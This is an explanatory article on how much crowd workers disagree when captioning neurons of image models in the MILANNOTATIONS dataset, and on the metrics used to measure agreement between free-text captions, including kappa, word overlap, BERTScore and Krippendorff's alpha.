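# How far people disagree when they caption the neurons of image models

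## What is a person asked to do when captioning a neuron in an image model?

An image model is a neural network that classifies or generates pictures. It consists of layers, each containing many small computing elements called neurons. Each neuron acquires its role during training rather than from a programmer, so anyone who wants to know what it does has to find out afterwards. A common method is to show a person the images that activate the neuron most strongly and ask for a short description, which becomes the neuron's caption.

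People who look at the same images often write different captions. These differences matter because researchers use such captions to train and score programs that describe neurons automatically. Most of the evidence comes from MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of about 60,000 captions that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Its captions range from "sea life" and "the crowd" to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". To interpret a difference between two captions, one has to know what the writers saw and what the researchers told them to do.

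### Units, activation maps and exemplar sets

Researchers in this field usually call a neuron a "unit", as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a unit is a learned filter. The network slides the filter across its input and computes one number, the unit's activation, at each position. The grid of these activations is the unit's activation map. In AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13 positions, so one image yields 169 activations per unit.

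Each of these numbers depends only on a window of the image, called the receptive field. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the window affects the activation in practice by covering small patches of an image one at a time and recording how the activation changed. In the last pooling layer of a scene-classification network, the area that affected the activation was about 72 pixels across on average, while the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels across.

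A grid of 169 numbers means nothing to a lay viewer, so researchers turn it into a highlight on the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, define the highlight as follows. Let $a_u(x,p)$ be the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$, after enlarging the map to a higher resolution. The threshold $t_u$ is the level that the unit exceeds at about 1% of all positions in all images:

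$$\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[a_u(x,p) > t_u\right] \approx 0.01$$

The highlighted region is the set of positions where $a_u(x,p) > t_u$. The enlargement works by interpolation, so the edge of a highlighted patch may not follow the outline of any object. Every unit has its own threshold, so a unit with no clear theme still gets highlighted regions, just as a unit that clearly detects airplanes does.

The exemplar set is the collection of images, with their highlights, that stands in for the unit. Hernandez and colleagues first define it in the abstract, as all inputs on which unit $i$ exceeds a threshold $\eta_i$:

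$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the unit's activation and $X$ contains every possible image patch the size of the receptive field. That set is too large for anyone to look through, so in practice the researchers keep the 15 images that activate the unit most and set $\eta_i$ at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations.

Fifteen images are a small sample of a unit's behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that the regions that activate a unit most strongly do not completely characterise what it does in the network. They defend using these regions on the grounds that earlier work got useful results from the same kind of evidence. In one experiment, Bau and colleagues identified the four units, out of 512 in a layer, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The strongest regions for these units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When Bau and colleagues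 switched off the four units, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. So a description of a unit's strongest regions can accurately reflect part of its role, at least when those regions match a concept as clearly as these did.

Captions for the units of an image generator mean something slightly different. A generator computes a picture from random numbers, so its units fire before the picture exists. Bau and colleagues highlight the part of the finished picture that corresponds to the strong activation. A caption such as "lamp shades" therefore names something the unit helps to draw, rather than something it has detected.

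### Why not pick from a list?

A label from a fixed list is easier to work with than a sentence, and no person has to write it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with ready-made labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their method runs a network on these images, highlights each unit's strongest regions (here the top 0.5% of activations), and computes how well they overlap with the pixels of each concept. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, summed over the dataset:

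$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the highlighted region of unit $k$ in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ the region that shows concept $c$. The unit gets the label with the highest score, and counts as a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

The same unit and the same list always give the same label, so there is no disagreement to measure. But the people who wrote the list have already decided which labels are possible. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to something outside the list scores badly, however clear its theme is. They also removed 29 overly general terms from the list, such as "machine" for a car, which limited how general a label could be. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, the method returned "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

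A 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues was the forerunner of the open-ended approach. The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit. Workers had to describe the common theme in their own words, mark the images that did not fit it, and sort the theme into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The researchers left the vocabulary open because they feared that a dictionary would bias the answers or hide interesting properties. To check that workers were paying attention, they included three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could not submit the task without marking these as misfits.

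Hernandez and colleagues also want sentences because a list of labels cannot describe behaviour that its makers did not expect. For example, one unit responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass alone, which neither "grass" nor "animal" describes. Evan Hernandez made a related point in the MIT News article *Demystifying machine-learning systems*. An animal classifier has many units that respond to dogs, so "dog" may be accurate for all of them but tell a researcher very little about any one. He wanted descriptions as specific as the left side of a German shepherd's ears.

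Open captions can also be searched. The same team took classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces, captioned their units automatically, and looked for captions containing "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". After checking the results by hand, they counted 142 units selective for human faces, compared with 213 in models trained on ordinary photographs. This search would miss a face unit whose caption used none of those words, such as one captioned "people".

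### The task in MILANNOTATIONS

The dataset covers units from seven networks. For each unit, the researchers computed an exemplar set of 15 images and showed it to three different Mechanical Turk workers, who each wrote a phrase describing the images. Workers saw one unit at a time. Bau and colleagues had also shown raters 15 images per unit in 2017, but only asked them whether a given phrase fitted.

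The researchers asked workers to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence. The instructions continued, "They might all show the same thing, or they might show several different things." The researchers also told workers not to mention that they were describing highlighted regions in images, which kept phrases like "the highlighted area shows" out of the data.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hernandez and colleagues describe the task differently, as asking people what is *common* to the regions. Suppose the regions show birds in nine images and poles in the other six. Someone who summarises everything will write "birds and poles". Someone who looks for the common element may settle on "thin vertical things", or may name only the birds. The printed instruction suggests the first answer, but workers must still decide whether a set shows one thing or several, and how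 broad a word can be before it stops being a summary. Zhou and colleagues had let their workers mark the images that did not fit, whereas workers on MILANNOTATIONS had to note any exceptions in the caption itself.

Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk and an acceptance rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short qualification test, in which they chose the best description from a set of options for each of two hand-picked units from VGG-16, a classifier outside the dataset. Passing showed that a worker could read an exemplar set and recognise a good caption, but the test gave no practice in writing one, and two units are few for teaching a shared standard of detail.

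Workers earned $0.08 per caption. They could take up to an hour on each one but needed about 30 seconds in early trials, which makes $9.60 an hour, above the United States federal minimum wage. Thirty seconds for 15 images is about two seconds an image, including the time spent typing. A worker who studied an exemplar set for five minutes would have earned at a rate of 96 cents an hour. The captions are probably best read as quick first impressions by attentive people.

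Each of the seven networks uses one of four designs and was trained on either ImageNet, which is mostly photographs of objects, or Places365, which is images of scenes.

| Network | Kind of model | Training images | Layers covered | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional classifier | ImageNet | convolutional layers 1–5 | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | convolutional classifier | Places365 | convolutional layers 1–5 | 1,376 |
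| ResNet152 | convolutional classifier | ImageNet | first convolutional layer, residual layers 1–4 | 3,904 |
| ResNet152 | convolutional classifier | Places365 | first convolutional layer, residual layers 1–4 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | convolutional generator | ImageNet | residual layers 0–5 | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | convolutional generator | Places365 | residual layers 0–5 | 4,992 |
| DINO | vision transformer, trained without class labels | ImageNet | first 100 units in each of 12 fully connected layers | 1,200 |
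| Total | | | | 20,272 |

More than four fifths of the units belong to ResNet152 and BigGAN, so any average over the whole dataset mostly reflects those two models. DINO, the only model that is not convolutional, contributes about 6% of the units.

Three captions for each of 20,272 units make 60,816, consistent with the paper's rounded figures of 20,000 units and 60,000 captions. Hernandez and colleagues' project page instead gives 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 descriptions. Neither the paper nor the project page explains the difference. The project page's figures also don't quite agree with each other, since three captions for each of 17,000 neurons would make 51,000.

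The captions average 4.5 words and use 4,597 different words in all. The mix of adjectives and nouns changes with depth in the network. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24.3% of the words for the first layer to 10.2% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 37.5% to 46.0%. In the generators the order is reversed, because their last layers are nearest the picture. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that layers near the image represent low-level visual qualities and layers far from it represent objects and scenes. If so, the workers' task varied by layer, from describing a colour or an edge to naming a thing.

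### What the captions were for

Ordinary captioning datasets describe one whole image at a time. The researchers needed descriptions of regions across many images to train their automated captioner, MILAN (short for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons"). This program takes in a unit's exemplar set (the 15 images with their highlighted regions) and writes one short description of the unit in English.

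MILAN does not simply return the caption that a person would most probably write. Hernandez and colleagues had noticed that many human captions are accurate but generic. For one AlexNet unit the human caption was "text", although the unit responds specifically to text on screens. They therefore had MILAN choose the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E_i) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

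The first term is high when a person would be likely to write $d$ for this exemplar set. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people write for all sorts of units, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set at 0.2, controls the size of this penalty. Both probabilities come from models trained on MILANNOTATIONS, so the workers' habits of wording affect the score through both terms, raising it in the first and lowering it in the second.

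Researchers also used the captions to evaluate captioning programs. Hernandez and colleagues held some of them back from training and scored MILAN's output by its similarity to them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) later tried them as ground truth for comparing captioning programs. A human caption used this way is called a reference caption. The program's score then depends on how closely its wording resembles what a few workers wrote in about half a minute each.

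## How is disagreement between two free-text captions measured?

Two free-text captions can be partly alike, so researchers need a rule for scoring their similarity, whereas agreement between labels picked from a list can mostly be measured by counting matches. Different rules give very different scores for the same captions, so an agreement score of 0.2 means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

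### Labels from a fixed list

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If a study uses two labels and 90% of all labels are "object", two annotators who assign labels at random at that rate will agree on about 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²).

Kappa statistics subtract the agreement expected by chance. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, had 120 examples labelled twice and found 86% raw agreement. It put chance agreement at 50% because each image required a choice between two stages of a process. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. If it had used 70% for chance agreement, the same labels would have given a kappa of 0.53.

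That study used Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators. In 1971 Fleiss, in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended kappa to items that each have the same number of raters, though not necessarily the same people. This suits Mechanical Turk, where different workers see different units. Let $n$ be the number of annotators per unit, $n_{ij}$ the number who put unit $i$ in category $j$, and $p_j$ the share of all labels that fall in category $j$. Then

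$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1), \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree on unit $i$, and $\bar P$ is its average over all units. In this invented example, three annotators sort four units into three categories:

| Unit | Object | Texture | Colour | $P_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
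| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

The average $\bar P$ is 0.67. Five of the twelve labels are "object", five are "texture" and two are "colour", so $\bar P_e$ is (25 + 25 + 4)/144, or 0.375. Kappa is then 0.47. Researchers often grade such values on a scale by Landis and Koch, where 0.47 is "moderate" and 0.72 is "substantial". Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their cut-offs, and kappa tends to be higher when there are fewer categories.

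Applying kappa to captions would require treating every distinct phrase as a separate category. "The legs of animals" and "legs of birds and animals" would then count as a complete disagreement, just like "the legs of animals" and "red objects". People rarely write the same phrase, so kappa would be close to zero even for annotators who had noticed the same thing.

*Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning* (2024) called Cohen's kappa not applicable to conclusions that annotators had written in their own words. The researchers instead had a second annotator redo 100 samples and measured how often the two answers were equivalent. Most discrepancies came from how annotators had split one concept into several parts. Reading the answers can reveal such causes, but it is slow. Three captions per unit make three pairs to compare, so MILANNOTATIONS would need about 60,000 judgements.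 Researchers therefore usually use a program to score the similarity.

### Counting shared words

The simplest similarity score counts the words that two phrases share. The method comes from machine translation, where one text is the "candidate" and the other the "reference". Precision ($P$) is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and recall ($R$) is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Swapping the two texts exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so when two annotators are compared, either caption can be the reference.

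Two workers captioned one AlexNet unit "the legs of animals" and "legs of birds and animals". The captions share "legs", "of" and "animals", so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is about 0.67. The third worker wrote "upper portion of animal legs". This caption shares only "legs" and the function word "of" with "the legs of animals", because "animal" and "animals" count as different words, and F1 drops to 0.44.

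The captions "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" share no words, so their F1 is zero. Hernandez and colleagues published both as examples, apparently for the same ResNet152 unit. But a snake is a long, thin object, so both workers may have described the same pictures correctly.

METEOR and BLEU, two scores from translation research, refine word counting. METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms, so it can pair "animal" with "animals". BLEU counts matching sequences, typically of one to four words. It works badly for neuron captions, which average 4.5 words. "The legs of animals", for example, contains only one four-word sequence, so changing any word removes that match. The choice of score matters a good deal even for longer texts. *DeVAn* (2023), a dataset of described videos, scored each annotator's captions against those of the other four. The same captions averaged 6.3 on BLEU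 and 53.9 on CIDEr, which gives rare words more weight.

### Comparing whole phrases by their embeddings

A sentence-embedding model is a neural network that converts a phrase into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training pushes phrases with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two captions with vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

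$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Comparing captions as vectors can give a high score to captions that share no words, but the size of the score depends heavily on the model that made the vectors. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* tested two captioning programs, MILAN and its own Describe-and-Dissect, on the output units of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class and the class name serves as the correct description. It scored the results with the text half of CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), a sentence-embedding model called mpnet, and BERTScore.

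| Similarity to the class name | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, CLIP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Cosine, mpnet | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Describe-and-Dissect does better than MILAN on all three measures, but MILAN's descriptions score from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the measure. The gap between the two programs is 0.18 on one measure and less than 0.01 on another.

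### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the precision and recall of word counting but replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model assigns a vector to each token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The vectors depend on context, so "legs" gets a different vector in "legs of birds" than in "table legs". The program then pairs each token with the most similar token of the other text. Let the reference have $m$ tokens and the candidate $k$ tokens, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between the vectors of reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$. Then

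$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the model gave the following cosines for the snake captions. The numbers are made up, and the example leaves out the comma.

| | long | thin | objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **brown** | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| **snakes** | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With "brown snakes" as the candidate, precision is the average of the highest value in each row (0.81 and 0.84), or 0.825. Recall is the average of the highest value in each column (0.84, 0.83 and 0.82), or 0.83. F is about 0.83, whereas word overlap gave zero.

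That 0.83 does not indicate strong agreement, because even unrelated sentences can score around 0.8. Cosines can in principle range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that actual scores fall in a much narrower range, which they tentatively attribute to the geometry of the embeddings. If all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, any two tokens have a high cosine. The matching rule raises the score further, because it compares each token with its closest match in the other text.

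To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues rescale them. They took a million pairs of random sentences from a large collection of web text, computed the average score $b$ of these pairs, and defined the rescaled score as

$$\hat F = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

The value of $b$ depends on the language and the model. With a round value of 0.80, a raw score of 0.84 becomes 0.20, and the snake captions' score of about 0.83 becomes 0.14. Rescaling never changes which of two texts scores higher, but it multiplies the difference between their scores, here by five.

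Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement between their workers with BERTScore. Their paper does not specify the language model or whether the scores were rescaled, but they probably were. The human captions average between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the network, and one automated method gets 0.01, which would be very hard to reach on a raw scale where unrelated sentences get about 0.8. *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning program trained on the same dataset, averages 0.38 against 0.36 for MILAN, so its developers seem to have used the same scale. The 0.36 is not an independent check, because it equals the mean of the 13 scores that Hernandez and colleagues printed. The 0.82 that MILAN received on the classifier's output units is probably a raw score, so it does not indicate a better result than 0.36.

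Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it generally tracked human judgements more closely than older scores did. For five systems that translated Turkish into English, however, BERTScore's F score correlated with human ratings at 0.50, while the older BLEU score correlated at 0.66. These correlations are for averages over many full sentences, so they are weak evidence of how well BERTScore compares a single pair of four-word phrases.

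### Chance agreement between captions

Random web sentences are an odd baseline for neuron captions. The captions are shorter, so each token has fewer tokens to match with, which may lower the score of unrelated pairs. They also use few different words, which raises that score. In the last layer of the BigGAN trained on ImageNet, workers wrote 288 captions for 96 units using only 69 different words, so two captions will often overlap even if their units have nothing in common.

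A better baseline comes from the dataset itself: pair captions of *different* units and see how similar they are. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, discuss this approach for answers of any kind, provided that someone can define a distance between two answers. Let $\hat D_o$ be the average distance between answers to the same item and $\hat D_e$ the average distance between answers to different items. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure older than their paper, is

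$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\hat D_o}{\hat D_e}$$

It is 1 when answers to the same item are identical, and 0 when they are no closer than answers to different items.

Two AlexNet units illustrate the calculation. One has the three captions about legs. The workers described the other as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The distance between two captions is 1 minus their word-overlap F1. The six pairs within a unit have an average F1 of 0.30, so $\hat D_o$ is 0.70. The nine pairs across units average 0.14, so $\hat D_e$ is 0.86, and alpha is 0.18. Some pairs across units score surprisingly high. "Legs of birds and animals" and "whiskers of animals and flowers" reach 0.60 because they share "of", "and" and "animals", which is close to the 0.67 of the best pair within a unit.

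Alpha has the same form as the earlier corrections. Kappa equals $1 - (1-\bar P)/(1-\bar P_e)$, and rescaled BERTScore equals $1 - (1-F)/(1-b)$. If one computed $b$ from captions of different units, the average rescaled BERTScore would be Krippendorff's alpha with $1-F$ as the distance. Hernandez and colleagues do not report such a baseline with their agreement scores. Its value would depend on which units are paired. Pairs from the same layer, where captions tend to be alike, give a higher baseline than pairs from the whole dataset.

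Braylan and colleagues warn that alpha is hard to interpret for free text. When they computed it for crowdsourced Japanese-to-English translations, the result depended strongly on the distance measure: 0.17 with GLEU (a variant of BLEU for single sentences), 0.28 with a count of letter edits, and 0.45 with BERTScore. All three values are below 0.667, which Krippendorff had suggested as the lowest acceptable value, but Braylan and colleagues considered the translations acceptable. Krippendorff did not expect his guideline to extend to data like translations.

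Alpha compares two averages, which is a problem because good translations of a sentence can differ a lot from one another and still be far closer than translations of different sentences. Braylan and colleagues propose sigma, the share of same-item distances that are smaller than about 95% of the different-item distances. They treat it as a lower bound on how much of the data differs from chance. On the translations, sigma was 0.81 with GLEU and 0.90 with BERTScore. To choose the distance function, they recommend another measure, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distributions of same-item and different-item distances. BERTScore did better on this measure for the translations.

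### Paraphrase, generality and real conflict

Two captions can differ because the annotators chose different words for the same thing, because one annotator was more general, or because the captions cannot both be right. A similarity score reduces all of this to one number. Word overlap can even put the cases in the wrong order:

| Captions | Difference | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "antique cars" / "old automobiles" | wording only | 0 |
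| "a peacock" / "peacock tail feathers" | generality | 0.40 |
| "red objects" / "blue objects" | conflict | 0.50 |

"Old automobiles" and "blue objects" are invented, and the other captions come from MILANNOTATIONS.

Embeddings handle paraphrase fairly well. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the older scores BLEU and METEOR both rate "people like visiting places abroad" as a better match for "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars". Conflicting captions are harder for embeddings to tell apart. "Red" and "blue" occur in much the same sentences, so a model that learns from context is likely to give them similar vectors. BERTScore did better than older scores on sentence pairs designed to fool paraphrase detectors, but that doesn't mean it can reliably separate "red objects" from "blue objects".

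Precision and recall can suggest that one caption is more general than another, but F1 does not preserve this information. If one worker writes "animals" and another writes "the legs of animals", the short caption has a word-overlap precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, which suggests that the long caption adds detail to the short one. F1 is 0.40, the same as in the peacock example. Precision and recall also show this pattern only when the captions share words, so it would not appear for "birds" and "peacocks".

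Correcting for chance does not solve this problem, because alpha and sigma are only as good as the distance they use. If that distance is word overlap, "antique cars" and "old automobiles" are still as far apart as two captions can be. Kappa avoids the paraphrase problem if someone first sorts the captions into categories, but that person must then decide how broad the categories are. "Bird" and "peacock" agree if both are sorted under "animal", but not if the categories are fine enough to separate them.

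Sometimes a reader can't tell from the words alone which kind of difference it is. "Long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" differ only in generality if all 15 images show snakes, but "brown snakes" is wrong if most of them show chains and poles.

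## How far apart are the human captions in MILANNOTATIONS?

People who captioned the same unit wrote only modestly similar phrases. Hernandez and colleagues published one average agreement score, measured in BERTScore, for each of the seven networks. The last two columns of the table below show averages of their figures for individual layers.

| Network | Training images | Agreement (BERTScore) | Words per caption | Adjectives (% of words) |
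|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.27 | 4.5 | 22.6 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 0.26 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.25 | 5.4 | 14.9 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 0.24 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.23 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 0.21 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The average score, weighted by the number of units, is 0.23. The scores are probably rescaled. If so, a typical pair of captions is a little less than a quarter of the way from the similarity of random web sentences to that of identical captions.

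The agreement scores of 0.17 and 0.27 would be much closer together before rescaling. The documentation of *bert-score 0.3.13*, a software package that computes BERTScore, gives an example that scores 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for the example's language model, RoBERTa-large. With that model, the raw agreement scores would be 0.860 and 0.877.

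### Do some networks have clearer exemplars?

Hernandez and colleagues explain the differences in one sentence: "Some models have clearer neuron exemplars than others." The differences are probably too large to be sampling noise. If the scores of individual units had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 3,904 units would have a standard error of about 0.003, and the gap of 0.04 between the two versions of ResNet152 would be about nine times the standard error of the difference. The margin is smaller if the same workers captioned many units, since their habits would affect many scores at once.

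The explanation that networks with higher agreement have clearer exemplars is hard to test, because the researchers published no measure of clarity apart from the agreement itself. Any pattern of scores would fit it. The table does rule out a simple version in which one training set always produces clearer units. Agreement is 0.02 higher for AlexNet trained on Places365 than for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but the same change of training set goes with agreement 0.02 lower in BigGAN and 0.04 lower in ResNet152.

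The design of the network seems to matter more. Both versions of ResNet152 score below every other network. This could be because their exemplar sets are less clear, or because of where their units are in the network. More than half of the ResNet152 units are in its last residual layer, the farthest from the image, whereas the AlexNet units are spread more evenly. But distance from the image can't fully explain the low scores, because about 41% of the BigGAN units are also in the layer farthest from the image, and both versions of BigGAN have fairly high agreement.

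The share of adjectives in the captions tracks agreement more closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 across the seven networks. Workers described one AlexNet unit as "red objects", "bright red and yellow objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow". English has few common words for colours, so people who notice a colour are likely to choose the same word. That could raise agreement even if the images were no clearer than those of other units. But seven networks are very few, and adjectives don't explain everything. The Places365 versions of BigGAN and ResNet152 have nearly the same share of adjectives, but their agreement scores differ by 0.07.

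### Vocabulary and wording by layer

The figures for individual layers describe the words in the captions but don't show which captions belong to the same unit. This table compares the layers nearest to and farthest from the image. For BigGAN, the nearest layer is the last one.

| Network | Adjectives, nearest → farthest (%) | Nouns, nearest → farthest (%) | Words per caption, nearest → farthest |
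|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 24.3 → 10.2 | 37.5 → 46.0 | 4.8 → 5.5 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 26.8 → 17.6 | 38.4 → 45.8 | 4.3 → 4.1 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 11.8 → 8.6 | 43.8 → 47.8 | 4.7 → 4.6 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 11.1 → 5.5 | 47.3 → 46.3 | 5.2 → 5.3 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 22.8 → 7.8 | 53.6 → 52.4 | 2.6 → 3.9 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 13.5 → 5.4 | 46.7 → 53.3 | 4.2 → 4.2 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 12.7 → 7.5 | 45.7 → 52.4 | 4.4 → 3.3 |

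Adjectives are more common in layers near the image in all seven networks. Nouns are mostly less common there, but in two networks their share is slightly higher. Caption length has no consistent trend. In the networks trained on Places365, the longest captions come from intermediate layers, such as the second residual layer of ResNet152, where they average 5.8 words.

Vocabulary is harder to compare, because a larger layer has more captions and therefore more chances for a new word to appear. Three layers happen to have exactly 2,048 units each, and so the same number of captions:

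| Layer | Distinct words | Agreement for the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, Places365, layer 0 | 1,062 | 0.24 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet, layer 4 | 1,728 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365, layer 4 | 1,970 | 0.17 |

A larger vocabulary goes with lower agreement here, but not always. Among three layers with 256 units each, the fifth layer of the ImageNet AlexNet has the highest agreement, even though workers used 693 distinct words for it and only 653 and 633 for the first residual layers of the two ResNet152 networks.

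Even a perfect pattern would be indirect evidence, because vocabulary size depends on how much the units differ as well as on how much the workers disagree. If a layer had 100 units that each detected a different animal, and three workers always named the animal correctly, their captions would contain 100 different words and agree perfectly. If the workers captioned another layer by choosing at random between "lines", "edges" and "patterns", they would use only three words and agree no more than chance predicts. Shares of adjectives and nouns have the same weakness, since two captions can contain one adjective each and still describe different colours.

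### What the averages leave out

Hernandez and colleagues did not publish agreement scores for individual layers or units, so the paper doesn't show whether people agree more about colour units in early layers than about object units in late ones. They also did not report how widely the scores vary around each average. An average of 0.21 could mean that most units score close to 0.21, or that workers agreed almost completely on a fifth of the units and no better than chance on the rest.

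The paper's examples suggest that agreement varies widely between units. For one ResNet152 unit, the captions are "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes", and their average word-overlap F1 is 0.67. At the other extreme, the unit with the captions "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" apparently has a third caption, "chains, poles and animals", which shares no words with either. Another unit is harder to classify. Its captions are "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other". All three workers noticed pairs, but the average F1 is only 0.25 because the first caption shares no words with the other two. Their BERTScore would probably be higher.

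The paper also doesn't report a chance baseline from captions of different units. The closest result is for Compositional Explanations, an automated method that labels units with short logical formulas. Its labels score between 0.01 and 0.03 against the human captions, so text that fits a unit badly can score close to zero. But formulas joined by "and", "or" and "not" don't read like workers' captions, so two human captions of different units would probably score higher. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.23 is above chance.

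The paper also doesn't say how the researchers combined three captions into one agreement score. They may have averaged the scores of the three pairs, or compared each caption with the other two and kept the better match. Zhang and colleagues keep the highest score when a text has several references. Measured by word overlap, the three captions about animal legs from the previous section average 0.50 over their pairs, but 0.59 if only each caption's better match is counted.

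Anyone could work out most of these missing figures, since Hernandez and colleagues released the captions for download. The nearest thing to such a reanalysis seems to be an appendix to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which used the dataset mainly to compare automated captioners. It gives the average similarity between human captions for 103 units of the ImageNet ResNet152, by layer:

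| Residual layer | Cosine, CLIP | Cosine, mpnet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.764 | 0.112 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.117 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.128 | 0.849 |
| 4 | 0.785 | 0.125 | 0.850 |
| All | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

Agreement is lowest in the first layer on all three measures, which doesn't support the idea that people agree most about simple visual features. However, the differences are small, and each layer contributes at most a few dozen units. The sample also excludes the worst disagreements, because the researchers chose only units they considered "reliable", meaning that at least two of the three captions had a CLIP similarity above 0.81. The table therefore can't show how agreement varies across all the units in a layer.

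These figures are hard to reconcile with the original ones. If the BERTScores are raw and come from RoBERTa-large, the overall 0.848 becomes about 0.10 after rescaling. Hernandez and colleagues reported 0.21 for the same network without first removing the units with the most dissimilar captions, and removing those units should raise the score. The two teams may have used different language models, or Hernandez and colleagues may have kept only the better matches. Even the average level of agreement is uncertain until someone recalculates both figures in the same way.

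### How consistently do people caption a photograph?

People also disagree when they describe a single ordinary photograph. Jas and Parikh (2015) measured this disagreement in *Image Specificity*. They collected five one-sentence descriptions of each of 888 photographs from different Mechanical Turk workers. Other workers then rated how similar each pair of sentences was on a scale from 1 to 10, without seeing the photograph or knowing that both sentences described the same one. Three people rated each of a photograph's ten pairs, and the photograph's specificity is the average of these 30 ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

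The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. A photograph of a snowy mountain scored 0.89, with descriptions such as "A snowy mountain" and "A mountain with snow". Children in an arcade scored 0.59 and a house with a porch 0.37. The lowest-scoring photograph, at 0.11, shows the inside of an airport. One person mentioned people waiting, another described the sloped roof, and a third wrote "A large bowling rink".

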